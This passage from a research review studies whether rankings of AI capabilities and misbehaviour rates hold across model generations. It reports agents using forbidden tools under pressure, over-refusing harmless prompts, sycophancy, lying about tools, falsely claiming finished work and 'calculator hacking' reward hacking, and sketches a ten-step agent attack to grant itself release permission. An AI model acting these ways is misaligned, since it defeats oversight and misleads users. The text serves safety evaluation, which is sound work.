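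Zhu couldn't repeat this on the newest models, because their developers mostly keep the parameter counts secret. But both studies suggest that a good part of the general factor comes from models getting bigger and newer together. The factor still helps a panel, since the next generation will be newer and often bigger too, but it might be a worse guide to a generation that improves in some other way.

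Krakauer has some evidence of this. On four benchmarks, the leading dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. By then, developers had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to prove a decline. Zhu's larger and later sample still has a single dominant factor.

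Rankings also depend on the choice of tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. This factor remained after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A panel that relied on the usual benchmarks could therefore miss creativity, which is partly independent of fluid reasoning.

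### What a general factor can predict

A general factor supports the prediction that a stronger model will score higher on most tests. Zhu tested the accuracy of such predictions by hiding each of the four work-like benchmarks in turn and estimating its scores from other information.

| Information used | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
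| Average of the other eleven tests | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other eleven tests | 81% | 0.43 |

Three factors predicted scores only slightly better than a plain average, and they did worse when Zhu used prediction methods built on decision trees. The gap between the first two rows matters more for an advance ranking. If scores on a hacking test had a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions from the average of the other tests would typically miss by about 9 points. But a panel can calculate that average only after the new model has taken those tests. Before then, it has to rely on something like the first row, with an error of about 15 points. The error may be larger in practice, because Zhu's method mostly estimated a model's scores with the help of models released after it, which a real forecast can't use.

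A larger difficulty is that factor analysis, like most AI studies, compares models with each other, not capabilities within one model. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a reasoning test and 10, 20 and 30 on a hacking test. The two tests correlate perfectly. If the hacking scores were 70, 80 and 90 instead, the correlation and the general factor would be the same, but every model would score higher on hacking than on reasoning. Standardising the columns at the start removed the difference in level between the two tests. So a panel could not tell which capability to rank first even from a general factor that explained 100% of the variance.

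The factor doesn't show when a capability becomes dangerous either. Suppose the agent maintaining a company's code in the earlier scenario would have to complete ten steps in a row to give itself permission to release software. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, the whole attack works in 0.6% of attempts (0.6¹⁰). At 80% per step this becomes 11%, and at 90% it becomes 35%. A test of single steps would show steady improvement while the chance of a complete attack rose from negligible to serious. The panel would need to know how many steps the company's defences require, and benchmark correlations don't include that information.

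### An uneven jump in hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting security flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines the two claims separately, using all the public evidence the group could find.

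For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because scores on several of the benchmarks were near the maximum and didn't distinguish them. Others had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

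The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

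This is a problem for the earlier sketch of an AI table, which put finding and exploiting flaws in a single row. An attacker needs both skills. If models could already find flaws well, their weakness at exploiting them was limiting attacks, and exploitation is the skill that improved sharply. A panel with one combined row might have recorded a moderate improvement and missed the jump in exploitation, which mattered most.

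Test results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were also uneven. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Every other model had failed every time, so a panel that looked only at completed attacks would have seen no sign of this in earlier scores.

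The case doesn't refute the general factor. Epoch AI's index contains only cybersecurity tests, so Mythos Preview may have been just as far ahead in other subjects. The contrast between finding and exploiting flaws is also partly due to limited measurement, because no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code still had room for higher scores. But a panel can't rank capabilities it can't measure, and a general score would not have revealed either problem.

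### Strong and weak tasks at one developer

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is closer to what a panel needs because it compares how one developer's agents perform on different tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A single score for "AI research ability" would hide this threefold difference between two parts of the same company's technical work.

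These two figures come from one point in time, so they can't show whether the order lasts. For tasks of different lengths, OpenAI has estimates from two dates in 2026:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but the agents still did better on the shorter ones. This is a small example of a ranking surviving rapid change, though an easy one, since one would expect longer tasks to be harder. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to give the agents.

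### Predicting which capabilities arrive first

Task length is the best-known basis for predicting the order in which capabilities arrive. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

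A simple curve of this type is p = 1/(1 + t/h), where t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. In METR's original results the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that continued, the horizon would reach sixteen hours after eight months, and a new model would succeed at half of sixteen-hour tasks. On this view, models become able to do tasks in order of how long the tasks take people.

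Nobody appears to have ranked a range of capabilities and then tested that ranking against later models, but there is evidence on several ways such a ranking could go wrong.

Some tasks are probably harder for AI than their length suggests. On the simple curve, the odds of success equal h/t. OpenAI's two tasks had success rates of 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the serving code, or odds of 3.8 to 1 and 1 to 3. Length alone could explain that gap only if writing the serving code took a person about 11 times as long as monitoring the run, which is possible but seems less likely.

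Tasks that call for judgement are a clearer exception. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be because developers can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but can't easily do so where success is hard to define. A panel that ranked capabilities only by how long tasks take people would probably expect skills like these too early.

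The speed of progress can also change, so a capability may reach a dangerous level sooner or later than expected even if the ranking holds. The Rundown AI describes a November 2026 METR assessment that found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a panel using the old rate had expected a model to reach some level in twelve months, the new rate would shorten that to a little over six months, with an interval of about four to eight.

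Part of the error comes from measurement. METR (2026) enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 in January and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. Its estimates for the same models changed, mainly because of the different tasks and random noise. So two capabilities with similar time horizons could swap places in a ranking just because the testers added tasks.

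The other common basis for prediction is scaling laws. These formulas, fitted to experiments, describe how a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. They don't directly give the date when a model will be able to exploit a software flaw. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues tried to predict performance on other tasks by condensing many benchmark scores into a few capability scores. Kearns found that the capabilities extracted this way fitted the original benchmarks too closely, and that separating model size from capability gave better predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks.

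Fitting a curve to each benchmark's scores and extending it also has problems. Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores on five benchmarks. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted two of them best, a straight line fitted two more, and a different S-shaped curve fitted the fifth. That last curve levelled off at 104%, although the test's maximum score is 100%. Each fit used only seven to ten data points, so the choice of curve could decide which of two capabilities seems likely to reach a given level first.

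### Which capability ranks carry over

High ranks are the safest to keep. If a panel ranked a capability high because the old model already had it, the general factor gives good reason to expect the new model to have it too. The capability may drop a place or two, but a panel that sorts into high, medium and low can usually leave it in the top band, as long as the setting and its safeguards stay the same. Rankings based on large differences in length between tasks of the same type should also hold, so a new model will probably still succeed more often at a one-hour repair than at a week-long one.

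A low rank needs more care, because a capability can rank low either because it could do little harm in the scenario even if the model were excellent at it, or because the old model couldn't do the task. A new model doesn't change the first reason. Ranks based on the second are less trustworthy, since the general factor predicts that the new model will be better at most things the old one failed at. The panel should retest the capabilities the old model lacked first, starting with any that need a long chain of steps to cause harm, and record the success rate at each step as well as the number of complete attacks.

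The panel also needs new measurements wherever models already reach the maximum score on the old test or a single row combines several skills. It needs them too for skills that depend on judgement, because good scores on coding and mathematics are weak evidence of those skills. For offensive hacking, this would mean separate rows for finding flaws and exploiting them, and a harder test for finding them.

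## Whether propensity rankings survive a new model generation

A more capable model will probably do better than its predecessor on most capability tests, but it may or may not cheat, deceive or refuse more often. To learn whether a ranking of these propensities carries over, a panel would want the rates of several behaviours, measured with the same tests across several generations. Little such data exists apart from OpenAI's data on real use. Some of the behaviours researchers have tracked hardly change between generations, and at least one has turned into its opposite.

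### Forbidden tools under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what a panel needs. The researchers put twelve models in simulated jobs and offered them two tools for finishing the task. The instructions forbade one tool and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always failed, with an error the model had not caused and could not fix. The researchers then raised the pressure in up to twelve steps, for example with tighter deadlines or demands from more senior managers. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool. Using that tool takes no special skill, so the score mainly reflects propensity.

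The scenarios cover biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources. Two pairs of models are older and newer versions from the same developer, so readers can compare the ranking of the four areas between generations.

| Model | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
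| OpenAI o3-mini (older) | 12.9% | 27.7% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| OpenAI o4-mini (newer) | 4.3% | 10.3% | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (older) | 72.7% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (newer) | 46.0% | 63.8% | 80.6% | 81.8% |

OpenAI's scores fell by at least a third in every area, and Google's fell sharply in biosecurity. But the order stayed the same in both pairs, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1.0 for each. With only four items, a random order would match one time in 24, so one pair alone would be weak evidence.

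The order is also much the same across developers. Biosecurity had the lowest score in all twelve models, and either cybersecurity or self-proliferation had the highest. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models' knowledge of code may help them find and justify shortcuts in cybersecurity, and that developers may not have trained them to avoid self-proliferation. The cybersecurity scenarios may also have been more tempting, in which case different tests might change the order. The four areas are settings for a single behaviour, using a forbidden tool, so they can't show whether cheating would stay above deception in a panel's table.

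The researchers then repeated the tests with harmless-sounding names for the forbidden tools. The tools did the same thing and the warnings remained. Google's order again stayed the same, while OpenAI's top two areas swapped places, which lowers that correlation to 0.8. The overall scores changed much more than the order did:

| Condition | o3-mini | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
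|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure, alarming name | 15.6% | 7.8% | 3.7% | 36.5% |
| Full pressure, alarming name | 33.2% | 15.8% | 77.8% | 68.0% |
| Full pressure, harmless name | 50.8% | 59.3% | 78.6% | 74.6% |

The newer OpenAI model was safer than the older one when the tool sounded dangerous but less safe when it didn't. The newer Google model did slightly better than its predecessor under full pressure but was ten times as likely to use the forbidden tool without pressure. A panel that ranked unprovoked misuse low because Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 3.7% would have been badly wrong about its successor, even though the four areas kept the same order under pressure.

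Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared a wider range of harmful acts. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions, in nine categories, for a simulated hospital robot. In most model families, instructions to delay an emergency response or tamper with medical devices led to more violations of medical ethics than instructions to steal supplies or damage the hospital. They think this is because tampering with a device can look like a normal clinical order, whereas theft is easy to recognise from the wording. They report the categories only for whole families, which mix older and newer models, so a rank correlation between generations can't be calculated from their figures. But the results suggest that some kinds of misconduct are more common than others across models from different developers.

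### Capability as a guide to propensity

It's unclear whether a panel could predict a new model's propensities from its capabilities, which are easier to forecast. Sehwag and colleagues compared each model's propensity score with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was about 0.10, which would mean that capability accounts for 1% of the variation in propensity. But with twelve models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.6, so the data can't rule out a moderate link in either direction.

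Under full pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79.0% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12.2%, though both were highly rated. Knowing the developer would not have been enough to predict the rate either, since OpenAI's o3 used the tool in 10.5% of scenarios and its GPT-4o in 46.1%.

Nakao and Takemoto, by contrast, found that larger and newer open-weight models (those that anyone can download) broke the rules less often, and that size and age each had a separate effect. The two results may differ because the tests were different. A model can refuse an openly harmful order more reliably than its predecessor and still break a rule when its own task is failing.

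### When the level changes but the order of developers holds

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares two successive generations of models from four developers. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, to draw out harmful answers. The researchers gave the same prompts to both generations, and human raters judged how harmful the answers were. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

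| Model family | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral (Mistral) | 62% | 55% | −7 points |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 39% | 34% | −5 points |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 19% | 27% | +8 points |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9% | 19% | +10 points |

All four model families kept their ranks, from Pixtral as the most harmful to Claude as the least, for a rank correlation of 1.0. But the gap between top and bottom shrank from 53 points to 36. If each family repeated its change in the next generation, GPT would reach 35% and overtake Qwen, which would tie with Claude at 29%. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but families can keep the same order across one generation while changing in ways that would alter it in the next.

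Part of the rise for GPT and Claude may have come from the newer models refusing outright less often than the older ones. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates largely to refusals. The raters also changed between the two rounds, though the researchers tried to adjust for this in their statistical model.

This ranking compares developers, which is not what a panel needs. The study's closest equivalent to a ranking within one model is its comparison of attacks with and without images. For GPT, the success rate of attacks with images rose from 9% to 27% between generations, while that of text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. If those figures are right, text-only attacks were more than three times as effective as attacks with images on the older model, and that lead disappeared in one generation while the developers kept their order. But the paper's main text gives conflicting figures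 for the older GPT model, with attacks with images slightly ahead. The order of the four developers is the same under both sets of figures.

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) covers more dimensions of behaviour, using scales where a high score indicates a fault. Across four major version changes, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Smaller releases within a generation showed no such pattern. Two of them lowered the score on 4 of 8 dimensions, and a third on 4 of 6.

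These counts show the direction of change but not its size. The ranking may be more likely to change when half the scores rise and half fall than when nearly all of them fall, although the changes could also be too small to affect the order. So a panel can't assume that a minor release preserves its ranking just because the average score hasn't changed.

### Habits that run in families

Some propensities seem to persist across a developer's model generations. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models for two opposite faults, refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, Meta's small models refused between 6.6% and 8.6% of harmless prompts and complied with fewer than 0.12% of harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen models rarely refused harmless prompts in any generation.

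A panel that ranked needless refusal and compliance with harmful requests by frequency would have put needless refusal first every time for Llama. That ranking would not have held for another developer, DeepSeek. On a second set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% of harmless requests and complied with 29.7% of harmful ones.

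The differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance), because each family had only a few generations to compare. Hasan and Biswas also warn that the pattern may not last. They think it comes from developers' aims in post-training, and they can't tell from their data whether those aims will stay the same.

Nakao and Takemoto cast more doubt on the idea that each model family has its own character. Average violation rates differed widely between families, with Claude at 13.5% and Llama at 80.7%. But among 45 open-weight models, family explained almost none of the remaining variation after they accounted for size and release date. A family might therefore look consistent partly because its models are of similar size and age. This analysis included only four families and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini, so it doesn't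 settle whether the same is true of the most capable models.

Within two of those excluded families, the same two faults seem to trade off. Across seven Claude models, those that broke the rules least tended to refuse harmless instructions most (a rank correlation of −0.89), and seven Gemini models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions, well above the Claude family's average violation rate. A developer that reduces one fault may increase the other, which could reverse their order in a ranking.

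In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) put models through short conversations in which a user applies social pressure, for instance by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, and those released since mid-2025 gave in 23% of the time. The way models held their ground depended on their developer, which is a subtler kind of persistence across generations.

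Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered an alternative. Meta's questioned the user's plan more than other models did. Google's cited their own nature or rules at three times the average rate, and OpenAI's almost never did. Release date didn't explain these differences. The finding about models citing their own nature or rules is the least certain, because the AI models that classified the replies agreed only moderately with a human on that category (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.80 or higher for the other categories that support the findings.

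Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) reported a similar result in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, without choosing particular behaviours in advance. They compared the answers of 32 models to 10,000 prompts and found that models from the same family clustered together. But the distances between families shrank over time, so a developer's style may become less distinctive. Style also matters less to a panel than how often a behaviour occurs, and knowing that a model will warn the user before giving in, for example, doesn't show how often it will give in.

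### When a behaviour reverses

Parikh's clearest case of reversal is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them. The test has 20 decisions between two reasonable options, such as calling a cat Luna or Willow. Each model answers yes or no to a neutral question about one option, and then to the same claim phrased as a statement with a tag, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The effect of the tag is the difference in how often the model says yes to the two versions.

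When a user added "right?", agreement rose by 4 percentage points in early GPT models, but the effect fell to −28 points over later generations. It went from +7 to −32 in Claude models and from +16 to −11 in Qwen models. A panel that reused its old ranking would have tested the newer models for too much agreement, when they actually agreed too little.

The reversal was fairly orderly, though, and two models released during the study fit the existing trend. A panel could have seen the effect approaching zero by plotting it over several generations, but not from a single old measurement.

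The wording of the tag also matters. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose in all 45 models, by an average of 19.6 points over the neutral wording. Newer models resist a confident user but still tend to go along with a hesitant one. The word "maybe" also weakens the claim, so a model may have better reason to accept it. Even so, a single row for sycophancy would combine a tendency that reversed with one that every model still shows.

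### Convergence, and a new kind of refusal

A ranking can also lose its meaning because the differences it recorded disappear. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a cautious model accepts a smaller sure amount instead. The sure amount at which a model switches measures its attitude to risk.

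Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as risk-neutral, because the offers went up in whole tokens and a risk-neutral model switches somewhere between 9 and 10. The smaller versions were more erratic. One went from cautious to slightly risk-seeking in a single generation, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were close to neutral.

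The researchers also compared older and newer models from seven families in up to 21 situations, including choices about crops, medical treatment and an AI system's own computing power. Ten of the situations noticeably changed GPT-4o's attitude to risk, 11 changed Claude Sonnet 4's and 13 changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In each model's successor, only a choice about investing a pension fund still had an effect. A panel that had ranked the situations by how cautious GPT-4o was in each would have found almost no differences to rank in GPT-5.6.

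The newer models also reached their answers differently. Most older models could already calculate the average payoff, but they let the details of the situation override it more often. Among GPT replies that chose the higher average payoff, the share that ignored the situation entirely rose from 35% to 93% from older to newer models. An old and a new model could therefore make the same choice for different reasons, and changing the situation might affect only the old model's choice.

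Not every developer's models changed this way. The newer Llama models, and the newer GLM models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, became more sensitive to the size of the stakes in gambles with no story attached. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of thirteen realistic situations. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to choose, a behaviour the researchers had not planned to measure.

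Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls. Opus 5.5 refused 70% of calls about situations involving AI and 33% of those about human affairs, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about an AI system's autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the safe option did, which suggests that the wording triggered the refusals. A safety filter returned the refusals without a reason, so they may reflect the filter more than the model's own judgement. Either way, a table based on Opus 5 would have had no evidence for a row on refusing to choose.

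These choices are about hypothetical tokens and scenarios, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the choices predict behaviour such as reward hacking. The evidence that attitudes to risk converged is therefore stronger than any evidence that dangerous behaviour did.

### Same model, different software

A company rarely uses a model on its own. An agent also needs software that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. Parikh tested whether this software affects behaviour by giving coding agents small projects in which a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when run in Google's own program, Gemini CLI, and in six of six when run in another program, OpenCode.

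This evidence is suggestive but weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if the software made no difference. The differences between models were larger. OpenAI's Codex went along silently every time, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which had older and newer AI models review the same research papers, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions or software. When told that about 30% of submissions would be accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 still accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changes to the instructions or software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The Claude comparison used only 24 papers, but under both changes for which the study counts individual papers,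 none got a better verdict from the newer model.

Behaviour can shift even when the version name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The provider can update the model behind a name without telling users, so the two tests may have been of different versions.

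Changes in behaviour are harder to explain when the provider has supposedly fixed the model version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one model's answers in June and August under a fixed version name. One component of its bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary care that it had answered before. It reasoned at length before 59% of its answers in June and before all of them in August. The study concludes that a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the model, and recommends recording the date of every test and repeating a few fixed questions to catch such shifts.

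## How well an earlier model's record predicts the next one

OpenAI can test carry-over more directly than outside researchers because it has records of what its models told users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026 to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour in four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They compared their method for forecasting how often a new model would misbehave after release with a much simpler forecast that amounts to reusing the old model's record.

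### Replaying old conversations

To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers took a random sample of real conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another AI model graded each reply for the 20 misbehaviours. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The forecast for each misbehaviour was the share of replies that showed it. After the release, the same grader read GPT-5.4's replies in real conversations, and the researchers compared the actual rates with the forecasts.

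The replayed conversations resemble ordinary use much more closely than hand-written tests do, and GPT-5.2 classified them as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. But the sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business customers, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

### The previous-rate forecast

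The previous-rate forecast is that a new model will show each behaviour as often as its predecessor did. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is also 65.

Williams and colleagues scored both methods by the probability each assigned to the observed counts. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. They finalized the simulation's forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release.

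The simulation beat the previous-rate forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, barely more than expected by chance. On average it did slightly worse (p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three). An earlier version of the analysis gave the simulation a better result (p = 0.20), but a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

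The average depends heavily on a few categories because the score gives common behaviours more weight. The simulation's largest loss was on fabricated facts, and its gain on lying about tools was almost as large. Most of the remaining gap comes from calculator hacking, which the simulation got badly wrong.

The old rates predicted well largely because many rates barely changed. Nine of the 20 rose or fell by a factor of less than 1.5, and the simulation was closer to the outcome than the old rate in only three of those. It was closer in eight of the 11 that changed more.

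This split is of limited use to a panel because nobody knows before the release which rates will change. The panel can only see where the simulation disagrees with the old record. Eight of the simulated rates differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the old record to what happened in only four of those eight cases, so a large predicted change was about as likely to mislead the panel as to help it.

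The simulation does better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, provided that one compares simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both cancel out. Williams and colleagues did this for nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got it right in 7. The previous-rate forecast can't predict direction because it always assumes the rate will stay the same.

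### How much of the order carried over

Williams and colleagues don't report how similar the order of the behaviours was from one model to the next, but one can calculate rank correlations from their figures. The table shows ten of the 20 categories, with the number of cases per 100,000 replies and, in brackets, each category's rank among all 20.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
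|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 (1) | 127 (4) | 322 (1) |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256 (2) | 281 (2) | 259 (2) |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 (3) | 339 (1) | 247 (3) |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 (4) | 92 (5) | 110 (5) |
| Lying about tools | 65 (5) | 198 (3) | 207 (4) |
| Harassment | 56 (6) | 37 (6) | 63 (6) |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 (11) | 12 (11) | 8 (16) |
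| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 (13) | 11 (14) | 32 (10) |
| Calculator hacking | 11 (15) | 2 (19) | 35 (8) |
| Extremist content | 1 (20) | 1 (20) | 5 (18) |

Spearman's rank correlation between the actual misbehaviour rates of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is 0.88 across all 20 categories. A panel that had copied GPT-5.2's ranking would have correctly predicted the six most common misbehaviours in GPT-5.4 and the order of the first three.

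The simulated order was slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.83, but both orders have a correlation of 0.92 when calculator hacking is excluded. Lower down the list, emotional reliance more than doubled, and neither method predicted the rise.

The figures for the nine kinds of harmful content cover all four models. The correlation is 0.83 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, 0.93 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and 0.92 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 it is 0.77, so the old order becomes less reliable over several releases but still has some use. Sexual content and harassment stayed in the top three throughout. Extremist content became about 18 times as common from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 but still came last, because it had started at only 0.1 per 100,000. The previous-rate forecast therefore ranked it correctly, although it greatly underestimated the rate.

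These rankings are by frequency, not harm. Sexual content involving minors was only 17th of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.2 and 14th in GPT-5.4, but most panels would presumably put it near the top for both. As in the earlier example of the agent that deletes data, large differences in harm would outweigh many of the changes in frequency, since about half of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or less. Larger changes are harder to outweigh. One behaviour became about five times as common and another nearly five times rarer, so their relative frequency changed by a factor of roughly 25.

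### Calculator hacking

An earlier model's record fails most clearly as a predictor when the next model shows a new behaviour, such as calculator hacking. In this form of reward hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a ranking of GPT-5's misbehaviours would have omitted it. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), no other misaligned behaviour in these models reached as high a rate.

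Williams and colleagues found that they could have caught GPT-5.1's new misbehaviour before release by rerunning GPT-5's past conversations with GPT-5.1 as the model and having an automated auditor look for unfamiliar faults. This is encouraging, but they already knew what there was to find, and the behaviour was common. It is also the only new misbehaviour they know of from the period, so how often the auditor would miss one is unknown. Sheahan (2026) argued in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some unknown failures will inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

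Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use, even though users had written the messages long before the model existed. The behaviour therefore probably came from the model rather than from a new kind of request.

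For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A forecast that reused the previous model's rate gave 11, about a third of the real rate. So most of the simulation's error came from the simulation itself, not from the change in rate between models.

Williams and colleagues considered two possible causes of the prediction errors. People may have talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had to GPT-5.2, or the replay may have differed from the real product. To tell these apart, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any difference between the replayed and real replies couldn't come from a change in what users asked. This difference accounted for most of the error for calculator hacking and for most of the other large errors. If the replay had matched the real product perfectly,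 the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

They suspect the main fault was in the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected it. The explanation makes sense for a behaviour that involves a tool, because a browser that works slightly differently in the replay could change when the model uses it. Confirming that the correction worked would require a forecast for a later model, checked against real use.

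OpenAI could not repeat this check for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, included forecasts based on GPT-5.4's conversations. By the time of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed its method too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. GPT-5.4 therefore remains the only model for which OpenAI has published a full comparison with forecasts that it fixed before seeing the results.

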